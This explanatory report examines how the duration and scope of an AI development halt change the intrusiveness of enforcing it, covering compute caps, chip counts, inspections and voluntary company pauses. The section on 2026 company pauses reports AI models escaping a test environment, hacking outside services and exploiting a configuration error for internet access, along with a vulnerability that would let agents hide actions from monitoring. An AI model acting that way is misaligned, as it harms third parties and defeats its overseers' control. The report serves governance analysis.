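# How the length and breadth of an AI halt change the intrusiveness of enforcing it

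## What enforcing a halt requires and what makes it intrusive

A halt on AI development is a binding stop on some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. Proponents who foresee an end to it usually call it a pause. Most proponents fear that AI systems more capable than humans could slip out of human control and possibly cause human extinction, and they want time for safety research or for governments to prepare. No international halt is in force, and the proposals for one vary widely. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, asked AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, contains a draft treaty for a worldwide stop that also covers research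 and could last decades. According to the Astral Codex Ten blog post *Pause For Thought*, a group of forecasters and campaigners who debated pausing in 2023 all thought AI dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant.

A binding halt needs enforcement because a company or state that secretly carried on while its rivals stopped could get ahead of them all. Each party will therefore want proof that the others have stopped. Getting that proof means counting chips, inspecting data centres, checking what the computers are doing, and perhaps questioning scientists. Critics of long halts say this monitoring would have to expand until everybody was under surveillance, while defenders think it can stay narrow. The two sides often have halts of very different lengths and breadths in mind, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

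### Duration

The parties can make a halt last for a fixed term, until somebody judges that a named condition has been met, or indefinitely. Finke (2026) compared these options in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* and reviewed the exit clauses of arms control and environmental treaties to see what states have accepted before.

A fixed term is the easiest to check because everyone knows the end date, and it has good precedent in START, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms, which had a 15-year term with an option to extend by five years. Finke worries that AI developers who expect the halt to lapse could spend the remaining time preparing to sprint once it ends. The parties may then have to extend the restrictions to cover preparation, which makes the agreement harder to enforce.

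Scher and colleagues' draft lasts until conditions are met. One condition they suggest is that alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) has a years-long record of solving its problems. Finke grades this kind of condition as tracking the danger better than a date does. But somebody has to decide whether it has been met, and companies with money at stake will work to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose. There is also little precedent, since none of the treaties in Finke's survey spells out criteria for ending the treaty altogether.

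The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, and neither did the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited American and Soviet missile defences. The missile treaty still ended in 2002, when the United States left under a clause that let either side withdraw after "extraordinary events". For AI, Finke recommends a five-year limit, with a possible two-year extension if the parties cannot agree on the conditions for relaxing it. A new organisation would work out those conditions during the five years, so the parties would have to found one at the start even for this fairly short agreement.

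### Scope

Scope is what a halt covers: the size of training run, the activities, the hardware and the countries.

Most proposals set a compute cap, a limit on the total number of calculations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the caps in four proposals, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Some proposals also set a lower threshold, above which a training run needs a licence or monitoring. Scher and colleagues' draft sets this threshold at 10^22 FLOP.

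Finke points out that a cap on training does not by itself stop progress, because better data and algorithms keep getting more out of the same compute. For that reason, Scher and colleagues would also ban research aimed at more capable general-purpose AI, but would still let people run existing models (inference). They warn that if someone had already trained a model that was dangerous merely to run, governments would have to control inference too, which would require more invasive measures.

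A halt can cover only the specialised chips in data centres or extend towards ordinary computers. Computing hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Which countries take part affects how long a halt is worth keeping. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China stopped, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

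### Training compute

Treaty drafters lean on training compute because it roughly tracks how capable a model will be and because outsiders have some chance of measuring it. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the formula for working it out from hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of one chip × utilisation × seconds of training

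Peak speed is the most calculations a chip could do in a second. For an H100 it is close to 10^15 FLOP at the 16-bit precision common in training. Utilisation is the share of that peak that the chips achieve. It is below 100% because they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. Erben and colleagues put it between 20% and 60% for language models. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide to the research group's database of AI models, gives 30% to 50% for large runs.

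Only a few models had passed 10^26 FLOP of training compute in 2025, but Epoch AI expects over 200 to have passed it by 2030. A training run of that size would take roughly 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% utilisation. Each chip would do 4 × 10^14 calculations per second, or about 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP over the 90 days.

The number of chips needed depends a good deal on the assumptions. The run takes about 64,000 chips at 20% utilisation and about 21,000 at 60%. The length of the run matters even more. Frontier runs usually last two to four months, but a developer willing to wait a full year could do the same run on about 7,900 chips. An inspector who looked only for clusters of 32,000 chips would miss a developer who cheated this way.

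Analysts can also estimate compute from a model's design, by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP this way, which differs by about 6% from a more detailed calculation. Chip counts come partly from public information and partly from the companies that rent out the chips, whereas this method requires the model's architecture and the size of its training data, which developers may treat as trade secrets. However, counting chips captures everything the machines did, so it cannot separate the training of a new model from other work on the same chips. To tell them apart, an inspector has to look at the work itself.

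### Three tasks for the enforcers

Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. They derive three tasks from it: prevent monitored chips from being used to break the rules, make sure new chips are monitored, and find chips that are already hidden.

Most monitored chips would sit in declared facilities, data centres that their owner or state has reported to the monitoring body. Inspectors would at first have continuing physical access. Koopmanschap and Barten add tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, security features on the chips, and reruns, in which inspectors repeat a declared job to check that the declaration was true. If doubt remains, the monitors can cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten expect these measures to be enough and do not think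 a lower cap would undermine them, since monitors check each chip individually. A lower cap would cost more to enforce, because more people could then break the rules.

Tracking new chips is feasible because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that goes with them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines for the most advanced production. Monitors could follow every AI chip from the factory to its data centre. In the worst case, governments could stop production.

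Finding hidden chips is harder, because the searchers do not know what there is to find. They can use satellite images, electricity records, sales records, informants and whistleblowers. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building, but a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and has cooling units like those on many shops and offices. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first task to fail as the cap falls, and that detection gets much worse below about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that this figure comes from one open-source analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But they also cannot rule out that an owner who works at concealment could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the 32,000-chip cluster in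 the example above.

If no new chip escapes monitoring, the search for hidden chips needs to happen only once, when the agreement begins. It would have to continue if new chips leaked from the supply chain.

### What makes monitoring intrusive

Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility and leave legal and sovereignty objections aside. Whether states and their citizens would put up with a measure depends on its intrusiveness: how many sites and people the monitors watch, what they may see and search, and for how long. Five questions make it possible to compare one halt with another:

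- How many sites do the inspectors monitor?
- How many people do they monitor?
- What do they see: a building, a power meter, a workload, code, conversations?
- What powers of search do they hold?
- Is the body that holds those powers temporary?

How much inspectors see can vary more than anything else on the list. A satellite photograph of a roof needs nobody's consent, while electricity records need a utility's cooperation. For on-site inspection, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes joint monitoring of the entrances chips pass through, for which START is the precedent, and cameras focused on the chips. Data centres already have security cameras, but international inspectors would get access to them or, more likely, install their own. Rerunning a workload to check it would also reveal its contents to the inspectors.

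Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes further. Inspectors would examine how medium-sized training runs work to check that they use only approved methods, and governments would interview researchers to make sure that nobody was pursuing a forbidden line of work. The draft estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is a tiny share of a country's population. But interviewing people about what they know and do all day is more intrusive than pointing a camera at a rack of chips.

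Search powers range from scheduled visits at declared data centres to challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand entry to a place they suspect. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours inspecting only the largest clusters, and perhaps only randomly chosen chips or racks within them, to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. Even modest inspections can meet resistance, as when Soviet objections to on-site visits hindered arms control during the Cold War. Searching for hidden chips requires wider powers, and Scher and colleagues would assign this search to intelligence agencies and domestic police as well as inspectors.

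Inspectorates take a long time to build, so a halt of a few months would have to rely largely on institutions that already exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, got its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

Intrusiveness is also different from expense. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a pause between two rival countries and counts the resources that monitoring uses, but leaves out the harm that transparency can do to a country's security. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman, whom Gan cites, think this harm is why arms control is rare. A fleet of satellites may be very expensive but draw few objections, while a few inspectors with the right to enter any laboratory would cost little but might cause a treaty to fail.

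A common claim is that intrusiveness grows with both the length and the breadth of a halt. The argument from length concerns breakout, a party's secret or open return to forbidden development. In Gan's model, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a party that breaks out reaches the frontier at which development paused sooner, and the other side has less time to respond. Deterring breakout then takes more monitoring. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme case in which training methods and hardware improve until someone can train a cutting-edge AI on a laptop, and governments must then restrict computing itself or give up. The argument from breadth is that each addition to a halt's scope requires monitoring something new, such as scientists when a ban extends to research. The claim combines several predictions, and some could hold while others fail. A longer halt might mean monitoring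 more machines but no more people, or it might mean a permanent body whose powers never widen.

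## A pause of weeks or months on the largest training runs

The least demanding kind of halt stops only the largest training runs, and only for weeks or months. The Future of Life Institute proposed one in an open letter in March 2023, calling on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than OpenAI's newly released GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key developers, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Over a thousand people signed at first, and many thousands more followed. The letter did not lead to a moratorium, and according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments were still refusing to slow AI by regulation in November 2026.

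Brookings argued in *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, its reply to the letter, that nobody could enforce such a pause. No American agency had clear legal authority to order one, and the government had neither the staff nor the technical means to check compliance. It would have to ask companies and universities to certify that they were not doing forbidden work, and it had no easy way to list who should certify. Unless a whistleblower came forward, a violation would be nearly impossible to detect. Data and computing power, unlike uranium and centrifuges, are easy to get and have countless permitted uses.

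Part of this objection no longer holds. Computing power in general is still easy to get, but the amount that a frontier run needs is not. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data indicating that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips. In the same article, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 newer chips, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. Few companies own that many chips, so listing those companies is no longer a problem.

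Anthropic has also begun working with embedded evaluators, independent experts who get roughly the access of an employee, according to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Whistleblowing also looks more likely than it did in 2023. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for pacing AI.

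Self-reporting is still the rule, however. Fist, Khan and colleagues found in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that companies disclose most of the important facts about how they automate their research voluntarily and in a limited way, or not at all. A federal bill introduced in July 2026, the FRONTIER Act, would make developers send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Legal authority also remains a problem. Amodei was still asking Congress in November 2026 to give the government power to halt the development of a dangerous model, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*.

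### A rule that allows only inference

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of options for slowing American AI companies. The simplest is a temporary pause during which companies must use all their compute on inference for outside customers and leave any chip that isn't serving a customer idle. The public could keep using existing chatbots, and the group thinks the US government could impose the rule with essentially no preparation.

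The rule is simple to enforce because an auditor only has to determine whether each chip is serving a customer. Any training run breaks the rule, whatever its size or purpose.

A partial limit requires much more judgement. In another of the AI Futures Project's options, companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and could use the remaining 5% to make their models more capable. Auditors would have to measure each share and decide which experiments count as safety research. The group expects regulators to find this decision very difficult, because much research serves both purposes and the companies know far more about it than the regulator does. It proposes making companies publish the code and results from the safety share, so a company that used this share to improve its models would have to show its competitors the research. But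 some code would reveal how a model is built, so the auditors would have to rule on exceptions.

The group also considers barring companies from using models less than nine months old for AI research. Auditors would then have to look at what a newer model was doing and decide whether it was AI research.

Even the simple rule could be evaded. Much of today's training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the developer strengthens whatever worked. The attempts are inference, so a company could have an outside firm run the model on practice tasks, grade the answers and send them back as training data. The chips would seem to be serving an ordinary customer. The AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data. It would prefer to have auditors with extensive internal access check this,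 but thinks staff interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough if the penalties were harsh.

The group calls the pause a stopgap until the government has rules under which training can resume. During the pause, companies could stockpile data for later training runs, and their engineers could keep making models cheaper to run. Safety experiments that need a lot of compute would stop too, and exempting them would bring back the problem of distinguishing safety research from other work. The pause would also be expensive. Transformer cites an estimate from 2025 that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference. On that figure, the company would have to find new customers for more than half of its chips or leave them unused.

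### The pauses companies imposed on themselves in 2026

No government has tried the inference-only rule, but OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work in 2026. Their announcements show how much an outsider can learn about a short halt.

In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI immediately suspended runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then decided case by case which could resume. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also stopped reinforcement learning (RL) training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest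 planned RL run on hold while smaller training runs and evaluations continued. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation, puts the delay to that run at a few weeks.

The two-week pause applied to models intended for deployment, but the model behind the attack was, according to OpenAI, one of several research models that the company never meant to release. A halt that covered only future products would miss such a model, however capable it was.

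OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training of its most capable models, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed RL training and internal inference on 1 October. More than three weeks later, on 23 October, OpenAI published *Securing our frontier model training environment*, its report on the new safeguards and the restart.

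Over the summer Anthropic suspended its higher-risk RL training environments for several weeks, according to its August post on its alignment and security work. In November Amodei announced that the company had also delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge body of data, for its next model from November until at least January. He said no security incident had prompted the decision (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Smaller research continues during the delay, and UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic will extend it if dissatisfied with its progress on security. The company is also testing a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors.

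Outsiders can confirm very little of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the developer's blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. It also notes that Anthropic had mentioned the delay in October in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That risk is a good reason to believe Anthropic postponed something, but the dates come only from the company.

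Earlier in the year, OpenAI let two outside groups that evaluate AI systems for safety, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal systems. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*. The public has even less evidence for judging a company's announcement that its training has stopped.

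Competition probably keeps voluntary pauses short. 80,000 Hours argues that pausing for a month gives a company's rivals a month's advantage, and a bigger one once AI systems do much of the research. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

A pause can be expensive for a company and still do little to delay dangerous AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay. The median estimate was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait has a larger effect in the same model, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if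 Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. These figures depend on uncertain assumptions about how AI will speed up its own development, and Lifland favours a much broader pause. Still, they suggest that the start of a huge pretraining run may not be the most important thing to stop, even though it is one of the easier things for an inspector to watch for.

### Pausing inside a national lead

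A government could require every company in its country to pause briefly, so that none could gain on domestic rivals that had paused. Foreign companies could continue, but a country with a long enough lead could pause, restart and still be ahead. It would not need other countries to pause, so it would not need to send inspectors to check whether they had.

How long the United States could pause on this basis depends on how far behind China is. In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, put the gap at six to seven months. It started from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch AI dates models by public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk would therefore add about two months to the American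 lead.

China also makes progress by copying. Its companies train models on the outputs of American ones (distillation), buy the same training data later at a lower price, and adopt techniques that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 to 14 months behind. The estimate builds on a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of that gap.

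The larger number is how far behind China would be if it had no American work to follow. It overstates how long a pause could safely last, because Chinese companies could go on learning from existing American models after the United States stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates the raw lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, roughly double Scher and colleagues' estimate.

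If China kept up its full pace while the United States stood still, which is a cautious assumption, a three-month pause would reduce a seven-month lead to four months, and a six-month pause would reduce it to one. If the lead were only four months, a six-month pause would put China two months ahead. A pause of up to three months is shorter than all of these estimates of the lead, but the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for would risk losing it.

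These estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk describes the evidence on distillation as useful but scarce. The lead also differs from one skill to another, and China seems closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software on its own. That may be the most worrying skill for China to be close in, because AI research and building cyberattacks are both mostly software work. Distillation may get harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. But theft could eliminate the lead overnight, and the AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep a determined state out of their systems.

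A more basic problem is that the United States cannot learn from public releases about a model that a Chinese laboratory keeps secret. The AI Futures Project answers that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. But the United States would have to notice in time. A pause no longer than the United States' lead can do without foreign inspectors but still depends on good intelligence about foreign laboratories.

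ChinaTalk looked at limits on compute or automated research and at longer safety testing before release, but did not model a complete stop. It expects the limits to shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer testing might even widen the lead, because Chinese companies would have fewer new models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily needing an agreement with China. Lifland doubts that this would provide enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than the American lead allows, so he wants an immediate pause to be the opening move in negotiations with China.

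### Which checking tools are ready

The most important tools for enforcing a domestic pause already exist: auditors with access to a company's internal records, interviews with staff, and protection for whistleblowers. METR has had employee-level access to systems at Anthropic. The AI Futures Project thinks government-backed embedded auditors should be sufficient. The government would still have to choose the auditors and agree on what they may see, and creating an agency that could compel audits might take an act of Congress.

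These methods rely heavily on people being honest with one another. Instruments that measure what the chips are doing would reduce that reliance, but they are much less advanced. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, Amodo describes its own pilot system, which combines network taps that copy the data flowing between machines with reruns of declared work. The pilot runs on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips, far smaller than a data centre with 200,000 chips. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* calls for the researchers, funders and programme managers that the field still lacks, and for work on the supply chains needed for large-scale deployment.

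The AI Futures Project also wants governments or companies to develop software checks. One is attestation, in which a protected part of the chip certifies which program the chip is running. Another is the zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a computation followed the rules without revealing its contents. A company could probably defeat such checks only by tampering with its own hardware, which the group considers unlikely. States have more means and motive to tamper, so a pause agreed between rival governments would need more tamper-resistant equipment, which the group says engineers would have to develop quickly.

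### How little a short pause touches

The AI Futures Project assumes three frontier companies in one of its worked examples. Even if there were twice as many, the auditors could station people in each one. The sites are also hard to hide. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, a cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 200 megawatts, and nobody could build one in secret during a pause of a few weeks. The government would therefore have little reason to search for hidden chips. The auditors would see a lot inside the companies, including commercial secrets and possibly customers' data. But they would have no reason to inspect universities, small firms or private homes, and their powers could expire when the pause ended.

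Enforcement can be this light because the pause leaves so much unmonitored. If it covers only the largest runs, companies can keep running small experiments and use the results as soon as it ends. The stricter inference-only rule would stop those experiments, but researchers could still work out better training methods on paper, unmonitored. Foreign laboratories would be free to continue. Chip deliveries would also continue, so each time the government renewed the pause, companies would have more computing power to use when it ended.

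## How many chips and data centres a worldwide cap must track

A short domestic pause can leave foreign laboratories alone, but enforcing a worldwide cap on training compute would require tracking every collection of chips on Earth large enough to break the cap. The amount of tracking depends on how many AI chips exist, how they are spread across data centres, and how many a forbidden training run would need.

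### The stock of chips

Koopmanschap and Barten start from 20.2 million frontier AI chips, a figure they take from Epoch AI, but the unit must be H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly 25% of the world total, which implies a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents. The number of physical chips is different because Google's TPUv7, for example, counts as 2.3 H100s, while most older chips count as less than one. An inspector counting chips would have to convert each model to H100-equivalents before comparing the result with the estimate.

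Public data on AI chips is patchy, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates chip numbers from revenue. Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in its 2023 fiscal year to $102.3 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Epoch AI divides this revenue among Nvidia's chip models, using the company's comments to investors, and then calculates the number of chips from estimated prices. The range around most of its estimates spans a factor of about two. Epoch AI is least sure about Amazon's own chips, for which it has mostly indirect evidence.

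These are also counts of chips delivered, many of which were not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, assuming that installation takes one or two quarters. The other 4 to 8 million would have been with server assemblers, in warehouses or in unfinished data centres. Inspectors who visited only working data centres could miss up to two-fifths of the delivered chips. They would also have to look for chips that Nvidia and others had made but not yet sold, which Epoch AI does not count.

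The same analysis suggests that stationing auditors in the leading laboratories would not be enough to enforce a worldwide cap. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. Much of the rest is used to recommend posts and advertisements, run openly available models or serve smaller developers. Most of that work is harmless, but the owners could switch the chips to training.

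Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the stock of 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 would grow to a little over 50 million by the end of 2026. The calculations below use the 2025 figure because Epoch AI has tried to trace the owners of that stock.

### Owners and buildings

Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to named companies. It finds that five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the total. Of the 4.5 million not attributed to a named company, 1.12 million belong to Chinese buyers, whom Epoch AI groups together. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller cloud companies, projects backed by governments outside the United States, businesses that buy their own chips, and research centres such as the American national laboratories.

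Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could also trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is unreliable because the error in Epoch AI's total is probably larger than the remainder. If the total were 10% too low, another 2 million H100-equivalents would be uncounted. Epoch AI's figure for China also excludes smuggled chips.

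Governments could do better than outside researchers because they can demand records. Scher and colleagues would collect several years of sales records from chip designers, distributors and server makers such as Dell and Lenovo, then compare them with owners' declarations. They argue that this would help even against secret state projects, because those projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

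An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch AI has a separate catalogue of large AI data centres, which it finds in public sources and confirms with permits, company documents and satellite images. The catalogued sites hold about 15% of the stock, or some 3 million H100-equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a similar dataset, which used public data on more than 500 systems and covered an estimated 10% to 20% of capacity. Both relied on public information, and Epoch AI's catalogue looked only for large sites, so a government could presumably find much more.

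Owners may also keep their chips abroad. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If those shares applied to the stock at the end of 2025, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents would be in other countries. An agreement between the United States and China would cover most of the chips but leave out more compute than OpenAI and Anthropic together were using.

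Inspectors would also need cloud companies' customer records to learn who was training what. OpenAI, for example, was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and it rented nearly all of them from cloud companies.

Koopmanschap and Barten take their data centre counts from *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study of the industry by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim. It estimates that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is a 70% confidence interval, so the true number could well lie outside it. Pilz and Heim thought that range was probably an undercount, because they were missing facilities in China and data centres that companies run for themselves. But the estimates cover all data centres, including many with no AI chips, though inspectors might still have to visit those to make sure.

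Construction has overtaken these figures, but it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI alone went from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the power draw of AI worldwide at tens of gigawatts in July 2026. If 20 gigawatts of this were new since the 2023 count, it could be spread over 2,000 sites of 10 megawatts each, which is above the top of the 2023 range, or over only 100 sites of 200 megawatts each.

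The second case is probably closer to the truth. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was about 80,000 H100-equivalents. A site that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, later reached roughly 700,000, with about 1.1 gigawatts of power. The number of large sites has therefore probably grown much more slowly than the number of chips, which makes the inspectors' job easier.

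### The caps that have been proposed

Koopmanschap and Barten list the caps in four proposals, all from 2025. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has the lowest cap. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, describes a "pause button" that would stop large training runs by restricting access to chips. *A Narrow Path*, a policy plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* both limit the speed of a cluster as well as the total compute in a training run. In the table, an H100 counts as 10^15 FLOP per second.

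| Proposal | Forbidden training runs | Forbidden clusters | Licence or monitoring required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | above 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
| Aguirre | above 10^27 FLOP | above 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | above 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | above 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given |
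| Scher and colleagues | above 10^24 FLOP | none given | above 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |

Koopmanschap and Barten list the 10^25 FLOP in the third row as a strict limit, but Al Ramiah and colleagues introduce it as an example of an initial ceiling that would trigger closer scrutiny. They propose that a panel of experts revise the limit regularly.

The caps differ widely in what they would forbid. The largest training run Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a cap of 10^27 would have allowed every run on its list. A cap of 10^24 would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly available gpt-oss-120B, at about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They also set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training, which is further training of an existing model.

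### From caps to sites

The next table shows the size of cluster that could break each cap in 90 days, and the size that could do so in a year. The 90-day figure is the cap divided by 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP, the work one H100 does in that time at 40% utilisation. The power figures use Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb of about one kilowatt per H100-equivalent. The last column divides the 20.2 million H100-equivalents by the size of the 90-day cluster, giving the number of such clusters that could have existed at the end of 2025 if owners had divided the chips as evenly as possible.

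| Threshold | H100s to reach it in 90 days | H100s to reach it in a year | Power for the 90-day cluster | Most clusters the stock could fill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 79,000 | 320 MW | 63 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 790 | 3.2 MW | 6,300 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 79 | 0.3 MW | 63,000 |
| 16 H100s | – | – | 0.02 MW | 1.3 million |

With the stock 2.6 times as large, every number in the last column would be 2.6 times as large too.

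The power figures are approximate. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts and 1.7 million H100-equivalents work out at 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while the figure for the New Carlisle site is about 1.6. The chip counts also depend on the number format. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100 a peak of almost 2 × 10^15 calculations per second in 8-bit arithmetic, about twice its 16-bit speed. A developer who trained in 8-bit at the same utilisation would need about half as many chips. Treaty drafters could account for this by weighting each calculation by its number of bits.

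Very few sites could break a cap of 10^27 FLOP on their own in 90 days, which would take about 320,000 H100-equivalents. In June 2025, the largest site known to Epoch AI had 300,000. At most 23 owners had enough chips across all their sites. The five biggest companies held 71% of the stock, and the remaining 5.9 million H100-equivalents could have given at most 18 other owners 320,000 each. The real number was probably a good deal lower, since many small owners shared the remainder.

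A cap of 10^25 FLOP would require tracking far more sites. Any data centre above 10 megawatts has enough power for 3,200 H100s, so Pilz and Heim's estimate of 335 to 1,325 such sites is a starting point. Sites down to about 3 megawatts would also qualify. The stock of chips limits the number of clusters at any one time to about 6,300. A reasonable range is several hundred to several thousand sites, including those of dozens of smaller cloud companies.

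A cap of 10^24 FLOP would require tracking thousands or tens of thousands of sites. The cluster would need about 0.3 megawatts, and the 2023 estimate for data centres above 0.1 megawatts was 10,000 to 30,000. Most of those were not full of AI chips, but each had enough power for about 100 H100s, which could reach the cap in a little over nine months.

Nobody seems to have counted the places with more than 16 H100s. The 1.3 million in the table is a theoretical maximum, and the real number must be far smaller because most chips are in huge clusters. Still, this threshold would cover university departments and AI start-ups, most of which could never afford a frontier training run.

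A high cap on training runs can still require monitoring small clusters. Miotti and colleagues would forbid only runs above 10^27 FLOP, but they would require licences for clusters of about 100 H100s. The licensing authority would therefore have to know about roughly as many sites as it would under a 10^24 FLOP cap. In return, the speed limit would lengthen the time a developer needs to reach the cap. A cluster of 10,000 H100s, the largest that Miotti and colleagues would allow, would need almost eight years to reach it. A cluster of 100,000, Aguirre's limit, would need nine or ten months.

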